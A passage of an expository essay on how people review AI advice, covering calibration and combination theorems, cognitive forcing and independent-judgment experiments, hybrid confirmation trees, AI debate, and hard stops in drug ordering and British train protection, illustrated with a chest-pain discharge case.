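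Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. The medical model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. But in cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, though its average confidence was 72.8%. Nine trials are weak evidence, but *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports a similar problem. The models it tested gave nearly the same confidence to every skin image, so a clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many that dermatologists found difficult.

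For now, a hospital shouldn't treat a language model's stated confidence as honest uncertainty until it has checked the figures against its own patients. The adviser in the chest-pain case is calibrated by assumption, so it has already passed that check, but calibration also has limits.

### Two honest advisers and a worse decision

Suppose that, for 20 invented cases, a doctor and an AI system each estimate the chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes".

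| Cases | Doctor | System | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The doctor gives "yes" an 80% chance in 15 cases, and the answer is "yes" in 12 of them (80%). He gives it a 40% chance in the other five, and the answer is "yes" in two (40%). By this measure, he and the system are both perfectly calibrated. If each answers "yes" above 50% and "no" below it, each is right in 15 of the 20 cases, or 75%.

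Following the more confident adviser gives the wrong answer in all six cases where the two disagree. An estimate of 80% is further from 50% than an estimate of 40%, so the rule picks "yes" when the correct answer is "no". The rule also fails in the two cases where both say 40%, which leaves 12 right out of 20, or 60%. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. Although both advisers are honest, combining their estimates in either of these ways leads to worse decisions than relying on either adviser alone.

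This happens because calibration is defined separately for each adviser. Across all the cases in which the doctor says 80%, the answer is "yes" 80% of the time. But in the three of those cases where the system says 40%, the answer is never "yes", and he cannot tell this from his own record.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that the problem is general. It considers any fixed rule that turns the probabilities given by two or more calibrated advisers into a "yes" or "no". Unless the rule follows the same adviser every time (with an exception for certainty), there will be some set of cases in which it is less accurate than every adviser.

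The proof works by constructing cases in which a given rule fails. If the rule doesn't always follow the doctor, it must go against him for some pair of estimates. Peng and colleagues construct cases with those estimates in which going against him is a mistake, then add others to keep both the doctor and the system calibrated. (The two "yes" cases at the bottom of the table keep the 40% estimates calibrated.) They do the same for the system and combine the two sets. In the combined set, the rule is less accurate than either adviser.

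The exception is an adviser who is certain. If a calibrated adviser's estimate is 100%, the answer is always "yes", whatever the other adviser knows. An estimate of 99% isn't enough, because the one case in a hundred where it fails may be the one where the other adviser disagrees. Based on this, Peng and colleagues suggest that either the person or the system should make the decisions, with the other stepping in only to correct obvious mistakes. For example, a doctor could override the chest-pain estimate on seeing that the blood sample belonged to a different patient. But a strong feeling of certainty wouldn't justify an override unless such feelings had always proved right.

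The theorem shows that a rule can fail but not how often it will, and the table is an extreme case. The theorem also treats all errors as equally bad, so it doesn't directly cover a decision in which one error is 20 times worse than the other. And it applies only to rules that use nothing but the probabilities, whereas a doctor who can see why the system arrived at 10% has more to go on. Still, hospitals often show doctors a single number and leave them to combine it with their own impressions. The theorem helps explain why this can work less well than expected even when the doctors have no bias.

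Combining estimates can work if the advisers' errors are independent. Suppose the doctor and the system were each as accurate and as confident as in the table, but their estimates were unrelated among cases with the same correct answer. Following the more confident of the two would then give the right answer about 76% of the time, compared with 75% for either alone. Hospitals can't count on this independence, because doctors and systems look at many of the same test results, but the errors may be closer to independent if doctors commit to an estimate before seeing the system's.

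The other remedy is to learn from a joint record of the doctor's estimates, the system's estimates and the outcomes. Anyone who had kept the table would notice that, in all 20 cases, the answer is "yes" when the two estimates agree and "no" when they differ. The pattern in real records would be far less clear, but Peng and colleagues cite several methods that use such data to work out when to rely on which adviser. The hospital would have to record the doctor's estimate before he saw the system's, and then find out what happened to the patient. Researchers have barely begun to study this in medicine. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one followed clinicians' decisions over time and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

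### Calibrating the system to its user

A person without such a record has to rely on common sense. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes one common-sense requirement. If a doctor would treat a patient at given levels of his own confidence and the system's, he should also treat any patient for whom both levels are at least as high. The paper calls a way of deciding *monotone* if it meets this requirement.

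Their Theorem 3 shows that this requirement can rule out the best decisions. In infinitely many situations, the system is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence rises and falls with the true frequency, yet every monotone way of deciding is worse than the best possible one. This can happen even if the system's estimate is exactly right given everything it can observe, because the doctor may know things the system can't observe. The result also holds when some errors are worse than others, as they are in the chest-pain case.

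The 20 cases illustrate this theorem too. The best monotone rule answers "yes" only when both estimates are 80%, and it gets 18 cases (90%) right. To get all 20, the doctor would have to answer "yes" when both estimates are low and "no" when one is high and the other low. A sensible person would not guess that rule from the estimates. Even the 90% rule is easy to recognise only after seeing the table.

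Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez identify a condition that removes the difficulty, which they call *human-alignment*. Let *h* be the doctor's confidence before he sees the system's estimate, and let *b* be the system's. Alignment is perfect if

P(yes | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(yes | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

If both the doctor and the system are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group must contain at least as large a share of true cases. The table badly violates this condition, because all patients are true cases when both estimates are 40%, but none are when one estimate rises to 80%.

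With perfect alignment, some monotone way of deciding is the best possible. With slight violations, it is still nearly the best, but how near depends on the stakes. For the losses in the chest-pain example, the bound in their Theorem 5 is 21.5 needless nights multiplied by α, which measures the violation. If α were 0.02, roughly a violation of two percentage points, the loss could reach 0.43 of a night per patient, almost half the expected loss from keeping the man in overnight. The guarantee is weakest when one error is much worse than the other, which is when doctors most need it.

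Designers can achieve alignment by calibrating the system separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the five cases where the doctor says 40%, the answer was "no" all three times the system showed 80%, so the system should now show 0% for those. The answer was "yes" both times it showed 40%, so it should now show 100%. In the 15 cases where the doctor says 80%, the system's old 80% becomes 100% and its old 40% becomes 0%. The doctor could then always be right by following the system. But this works only if he enters his own estimate first and the hospital has enough past cases at each level of his confidence.

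The evidence that alignment helps real people is suggestive. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks in which people had decided with an AI's help. Decisions tended to be better where the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with people's own, but the tasks could differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also cite a finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated figures. Multicalibration is a better response to that finding than exaggerating, for instance by showing a doctor 30% to make them take a 10% risk seriously, because multicalibrated figures remain true.

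A later paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), examines whether people could learn the best way of deciding from experience. It measures this by *regret*, the total loss compared with someone who had used the best rule from the start. Suppose a doctor has five levels of confidence and the system can show a hundred different values. In general, he may have to learn what to do for each of the 500 combinations, and over *T* decisions the regret of any learner can grow at least in proportion to √(5 × 100 × *T*). With perfect alignment, he needs to learn only five cut-offs, one for each level of his own confidence. A simple learning method then keeps regret to the order of √(5 × *T* × log *T*), however many values the system can show.

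With the chest-pain costs, their formula again gives a cut-off of 4.8%, but this cut-off applies to the chance of a heart attack given both the system's estimate and the doctor's own. Suppose the doctor can only send patients home or keep them in hospital overnight. If his examination halves the odds of a heart attack, he can discharge patients with a system estimate of up to about 9.1%. If it doubles the odds, he should keep everyone with a system estimate above about 2.4%.

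Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested their learning method on data from two earlier experiments and found that it could still help when alignment was imperfect. Because they tested an algorithm, we don't know whether doctors would learn faster too. They also assume that the learner finds out the truth after every decision. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive often does find out, but a doctor who sends a patient home and hears nothing more about them does not.

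### Ten per cent of what, and compared with what

None of this would have helped the chest-pain doctor unless he knew what threshold to compare the 10% with. The experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues used questions with factual answers. People can sensibly accept such an answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so they don't need to be told that the threshold is 50%. A doctor who uses the same threshold in the emergency department will read 10% as "no".

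The same probability can justify opposite decisions. A 10% chance of a heart attack is more than twice what is needed to justify a night in hospital, but a 10% chance of a cracked rib doesn't justify one. The decision depends on how the harm of a missed diagnosis compares with that of a needless night in hospital, and neither better calibration nor aligning the system with its user can supply that comparison. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez treat the value of each outcome as given, but the doctor had apparently never worked out how many needless nights were worth accepting to avoid missing one heart attack.

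Supporters of structured advice want a fuller display, which would have shown the threshold beside the 10%. Neither Villavicencio and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues tested such a display. A simple trial could show half the doctors the percentage alone and the other half the percentage with the threshold, then compare which patients each group sends home.

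## Whether forced reflection and independent judgment help

Reviewers may miss an AI's errors because they see its answer before they have thought about the case. If so, a hospital could improve human review by changing the workflow while still leaving the decision to doctors. It could require doctors to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, collect the doctor's and the AI's judgments separately, or have the AI present arguments for both sides. Researchers have tested all three, with mixed results.

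### Thinking before looking

Cognitive forcing is older than AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. Results there were mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, and a study in which training in cognitive forcing didn't reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

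The best-known experiment with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In others, the workers had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. These three forcing designs worked about equally well.

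| Condition | Found the ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion visible at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of workers who followed it from 64% to 48%. Their accuracy on those meals rose 19 points but was still much lower than that of people without AI. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, that gain should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which suggests that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right. That drop is small enough to be chance. If it is real and people behaved the same way with other AIs, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about one time in five.

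The workers who most liked and trusted the system tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital probably shouldn't choose a design by asking its staff which one they prefer.

Later evidence is divided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. It lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped, and common kinds of explanation and displays of uncertainty among those that had no effect. But it cites only one study for cognitive forcing, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

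Yan (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a study of 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Two-thirds worked through 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of which were misleading, and the rest had no AI. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and advised the teacher to call on students at random. Participants had to choose both the right plan and the right reason for it.

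When the AI's advice was misleading, participants who made their own judgment before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. With misleading advice, participants who judged first did about as well as people with no AI, so judging first seems to have prevented most of the harm.

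Yan didn't preregister the analysis, and the "right" answers were the ones a panel of seven experts preferred. The benefit of judging first also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If one recommendation in ten had been misleading, the same rates would give overall accuracy of 64.0% for judging first and 63.3% for seeing the recommendation first.

### Doctors and a failing AI

Hospitals also need reviewers to notice when a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings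 to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, recorded a judgment, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At the start, participants did worse than the AI. Later they did better than the AI but worse than people judging alone. The judgments participants recorded before seeing the AI's answer stayed about equally accurate throughout, so some participants must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

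Judging first didn't improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the groups changed across the four sets of recordings by more than chance would easily explain. But the final gap alone is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and the usual test requires about 2. The experiment therefore doesn't support judging first, but it is only weak evidence that doing so causes harm.

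Few participants noticed the failure. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked about changes. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, even though its last ten answers were all wrong. Participants who judged first became less confident in their own initial judgments, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, an accuracy figure that was correct when the designer published it can do harm once it is out of date.

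Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits. More than a third of the participants were still students, though experience didn't affect the results. Everyone worked in a laboratory on one narrow task, with no patient to examine. The AI failed quickly, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. It also failed in the same order for everyone, and that order may have affected the scores. On the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong and the pictures also didn't match the sounds, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the low scores. Schlicker and colleagues expect tiredness and time pressure to make the task harder in a real clinic.

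The trainee teachers may have benefited more from judging first because they could return to the written scenario and find evidence against a bad recommendation, whereas a doctor who isn't sure about a faint murmur can only listen again. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but this explanation would fit the emissions experiment, in which workers caught the errors that were easy to check and missed most of the others.

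The best kind of help may also vary with the person and the case. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned from 142 people's decisions which of four kinds of help to give with exercise prescriptions. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate when the program chose their help case by case than when they always got the same kind. People who dislike effortful thinking asked for advice less than half as often as people who enjoy such thinking, so advice offered only on request may be least likely to reach those who think least about a case.

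Cognitive forcing is mainly a defence against wrong advice, and the advice the chest-pain doctor received was right. If he had first recorded "muscle strain, send home", he would have had a position to defend when he saw the 10% figure. Yan also warns that committing to an answer can make people slower to accept a correction. The doctor's written judgment could still have been useful to the hospital if someone else had compared it with the system's.

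### Keeping the judgments apart

An AI adviser gives people a difficult task, which is to work out when the advice is better than their own answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a procedure that avoids this, called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer decides it.

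Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets to calculate how well the tree would have worked. The data covered more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI, then compared the tree's answers with those of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate than the people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a tiebreaker in roughly 20–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

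The tree did better mainly because people with advice seldom changed their minds. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted a right one. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. So the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree was more accurate overall.

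Two formulas show how this works for a yes-or-no decision. Let *p* be a person's accuracy and *a* the AI's. Among cases where the AI contradicts the person's first answer, let *h* be the share of right advice that people accept and *f* the share of wrong advice that they accept. If errors are independent, then:

- accuracy with advice = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*
- accuracy of the tree = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*

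In each formula, the terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and people accept 34% of right opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. Then:

- advice gives 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 75.4%;
- the tree gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%.

People with advice would do worse than the AI alone, while the tree would do slightly better than the AI.

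Real errors aren't independent, because a blurred image or an unusual patient tends to mislead everyone. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, whereas the two figures would be equal if errors were independent. Replacing the example's 70% with those two figures lowers the tree's accuracy to 79.6%. Its lead over advice falls from about 7 points to about 4, close to what Berger and colleagues measured, and it no longer beats the AI alone. The tree also can't catch a mistake that the first person and the AI both make, because they agree and nobody calls a tiebreaker. The averages in the data imply that this happened in about 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if errors had been independent.

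The tree's lead over advice also depends on how willing people are to change their minds. The doctors who used CORA accepted 64% of the correct advice that contradicted their own judgment and 35% of the wrong advice that did. At those rates, advice in the example would give 80.5%, slightly better than the tree with realistic tiebreakers. A hospital should therefore measure how its own doctors respond to advice before it pays for second opinions.

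The tree also depends on people being good at the task. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or related information. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three in which it was less accurate involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people got right only 51% of the time without help. In other tasks, the least accurate people did about 17 points better in a tree with a highly accurate tiebreaker than with AI advice. With a poor tiebreaker, people at every level of accuracy did one to three points worse than with advice. It would make sense for a hospital to have junior doctors make first judgments and senior ones settle disagreements.

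These results come from recombining old answers, so they don't show how the tree would work in practice. The people whose answers served as tiebreakers didn't know that anyone had disagreed, whereas a real tiebreaker would, and might guess which answer came from the AI. The tree also uses more labour than advice does, between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from keeping judgments independent and how much from adding a person.

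The tree could have caught the chest-pain discharge if the hospital had first used the 4.8% threshold to turn the system's estimate into a decision. The 10% estimate would then have meant keeping the patient, and because the doctor wanted to send him home, the disagreement would have brought in a second doctor. But Berger and colleagues' accuracy figures count all errors equally, which doesn't suit this decision. When a disagreement concerns a discharge, the hospital might do better to wait for the second blood test, which is likely to be more reliable than a second doctor with the same incomplete evidence.

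### Counterarguments and questions

Designers can also keep a single reviewer and change what the system presents. Adding more material has had little benefit. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with AI advice, and adding a language model's analysis had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

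A display can also raise accuracy without making people better at judging the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice split up by type of data in a preregistered experiment. Across the displays, for each point people gained in following right advice, they lost about 0.88 points in rejecting wrong advice, almost what would happen if they simply agreed with the AI more often. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, agreeing more often still raised accuracy. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

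*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gave recommendations with one that played devil's advocate, arguing against the user's view. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. It might have stopped the chest-pain doctor from discharging the man, but it might also have persuaded another doctor to discharge a patient who needed to stay.

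Devil's advocates may be more useful in groups. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member of a group said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member preferred to decide without it "because it's better to use less energy". Staff in a busy emergency department might well feel the same way.

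There is less evidence about systems that ask questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which people became better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a language model's answers. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested reflective questions written by an AI and found little effect on how accurate or reliable people thought the system was. This result concerns people's opinions of the system, but a reflection machine in a hospital would have to improve its users' decisions.

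### Debate

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped a false claim would be hard to defend against an equally able opponent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before an AI debate to 70.1% after it. With a single AI adviser that argued for one side, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates changed a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser.

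This comparison favours debate, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people reached the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten the debate. So debate looks most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, and less useful to a hospital that has already checked its adviser against its own patients.

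A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a similar benefit. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments, and non-experts' accuracy in judging the claims rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI advocate brought no improvement. The starting figure was low because the researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Guessing would have scored 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

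Carro and colleagues describe earlier results on debate as mixed. Debate has helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but without that advantage it hasn't consistently done better than letting the judge answer directly. Questioning a single model isn't a reliable substitute either. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who discussed questions with a language model did worse than the model alone, although some got useful information by probing it when its guess was wrong.

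All these debates were about facts, not about how large a risk is acceptable. A debate might have helped the chest-pain doctor if one side had argued that he should wait for the second test, but none of these experiments tested that kind of decision.

### Which formats have evidence behind them

The best-supported format is to collect separate judgments and combine them by a fixed rule. It worked in all ten of Berger and colleagues' datasets, though it still needs a trial with real tiebreakers. Having reviewers judge before they see the advice has some support where they can check the advice against evidence in front of them, but Schlicker and colleagues' results suggest that hospitals shouldn't rely on this order to reveal a failing system. Debate has support as a replacement for an adviser of unknown reliability. Devil's advocates, reflective questions and longer analyses have weaker support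 because they have shown little effect on decisions or have replaced one kind of error with another.

In the chest-pain case, the hospital could have the doctor enter "discharge" or "keep" before he sees the estimate. Whenever his decision conflicted with the estimate, the hospital could refer the case to a senior colleague or hold the patient for the second test. Unlike cognitive forcing, this could prevent the discharge even if the doctor never changed his mind.

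## What hard limits prevent and what they cost

A rule that kept the man in hospital for a second blood test would be a hard stop, and it would also keep some patients whose doctors had good reason to send them home. Hospitals, railways and software companies have used both dismissible warnings and firmer limits. Their experience gives some idea of how many errors each prevents and how many justified actions it blocks.

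### A nearly hard stop on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a stricter approach, which began in August 2006 with 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training. The ordering software refused to process the second drug for half the clinicians, while the other half got the usual phone call.

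The refusal was only "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get round it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering on screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered an alert. Penn Medicine calls this a four-fold improvement. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that must refer to the odds, because the share of orders that clinicians re-entered fell only by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

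Even that result may overstate the alert's effect. Ten minutes is long enough to react to a pop-up, but a pharmacist might not have phoned by then, so some clinicians in the other group may have changed the prescription later. The 194 alerts also concerned only 52 patients, which suggests that some clinicians tried the same order repeatedly. The alert became steadily less effective after the first three months, though the two groups still differed at the end. The trial also compared the hard stop only with a pharmacist's phone call, not with an ordinary warning that clinicians could dismiss.

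The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection didn't get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. These four were about one in 13 of the patients whose prescriptions triggered the alert. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial six months into a planned seven. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without the alert.

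The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It prohibited the combination "except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and told anyone ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first. It made no exception for a patient who urgently needed warfarin, which was involved in two of the four delays.

### Warnings that doctors can dismiss

Ordinary alerts seldom hold up treatment for long, because doctors override so many of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, cites an older review that found override rates of 49% to 96%. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient in question, so these rates don't show that doctors are careless, and even a doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may be right every time.

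Dismissible alerts still seem worth having. Almost all of the 69 studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patients' outcomes reported better outcomes too. But an alert can do harm when doctors follow it. After one hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, infections at the surgical site increased.

Hard stops probably need to be rare for doctors to tolerate them. TechTarget quotes a review in which one study attributed doctors' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely the software blocked them. The reviewers also want hospitals to involve users in the design and check for possible harms. But rarity isn't enough by itself. The ethics board stopped the Pennsylvania trial even though only about 4% of prescriptions for the two drugs met the conditions for an alert.

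### The horn and the brake

British train drivers have worked with both kinds of safeguard. The older one, the Automatic Warning System, sounds a bell in the cab when the signal ahead is green and a horn when it is yellow or red. The driver must press a button to acknowledge the horn, or the brakes come on. Once the driver has pressed it, the system leaves the braking to them.

Pressing the button became a habit for many drivers. McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers for *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and 155 (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. In a small sample of data from a train's recorder, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded in seven of 11 warnings, apparently because he had seen the equipment on the track. In the other four, he took an average of 0.6 seconds to press it.

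The habit is understandable because the horn often requires no action. The same horn sounds for caution signals, red signals and many speed restrictions. In five of the 11 cases the driver accelerated, which McLeod and colleagues say is usually legitimate. But between 1996 and 2002, drivers most often passed red signals because they had failed to respond to an earlier caution signal. Typically they had cancelled the warning and then not braked.

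A newer safeguard, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), brakes the train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Britain sped up its installation after the Ladbroke Grove collision in 1999 and finished in 2003. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015) reports that the industry fitted TPWS to about 13,000 signals, 42% of the total, and that the system originally cost about £560 million.

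Rail Engineer reports that the risk from trains passing red signals fell by around 80% between March 2001 and September 2006. It credits TPWS "together with other industry improvements". These included a campaign to reduce such errors and the withdrawal of an old type of carriage. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, credits TPWS itself with a 60% reduction in the combined risk from passing red signals, speeding and hitting buffers.

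Accident records partly separate the effect of TPWS from other causes. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, lists 15 fatal accidents between 1967 and 2001 in which a train passed a red signal into another train's path. There were none between 2002 and 2019, when the earlier rate per kilometre would have produced about ten. Accidents that automatic protection could not have prevented also fell, from 47 to two, so the railway was becoming safer in other ways. But the rate of those accidents had been falling for decades, from 7.1 per billion train-kilometres in 1967–71 to 0.4 in 1997–2001, while the rate of red-signal accidents stayed between 0.8 and 1.4. The red-signal rate fell to zero only in the period when TPWS came into use. Newer carriages may have made some collisions survivable, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole change.

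Drivers could reset TPWS after it had stopped the train and drive on without the signaller's permission. A minister told Parliament that drivers could not switch the system off, so no trains had passed red signals because drivers had cancelled it (Hansard, 2003). But the Strategy Group reports a series of cases in the system's early years in which drivers reset it and drove on. McLeod and colleagues describe how this might happen: the driver doesn't notice the TPWS light, assumes that a fault triggered the brakes, and sets off again. The rail regulator, ORR (2025), still lists this as a risk, though it says that the latest equipment reduces it.

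TPWS also enforces some speed limits, and in doing so it sometimes stopped trains that were not in danger. The Strategy Group worried that these unnecessary stops lowered drivers' opinion of the system and made them more willing to reset it and drive on after a justified stop. Drivers learned which sites caused trouble, and unnecessary stops at speed restrictions fell from 59 a month in 2004–05 to 36 a month in 2012–14. A block can also fail physically, because automatic brakes can't stop a train quickly on slippery rails.

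Red signals suit a hard stop unusually well. A driver has no good reason to pass one without the signaller's permission, and an unnecessary stop usually delays the train by only a few minutes. Even so, the industry didn't fit TPWS to most of the 17,000 to 18,000 signals on plain track, where the danger is lower than at junctions. Fitting one signal costs about £25,000, and the Strategy Group calculated that the remaining risk on plain track would justify fitting 630 at most.

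### Letting the system choose the shortlist

A designer can also remove the worst options and let the person choose among the rest. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 online participants, who each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to some neighbouring tiles.

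An AI trained on the game gave every burning tile a score, which the researchers rescaled so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0. Players could choose only tiles that satisfied

*score* + *small random boost* ≥ 1 − *ε*.

Players could always choose the best tile. With *ε* at 1, they could choose any burning tile, and with *ε* at 0 they usually had only one choice. The researchers tried dozens of values in between, and players did best when *ε* was around 0.1.

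At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people with a free choice. The score is roughly the number of tiles lost to fire, so about 30% less of the forest burned. The AI playing alone was much better than unaided people, but the players still did 2.31% better than the AI, which people with AI advice often fail to do. The AI had the same information about the forest as the players, so the players probably helped by choosing better between tiles that the AI rated almost equally.

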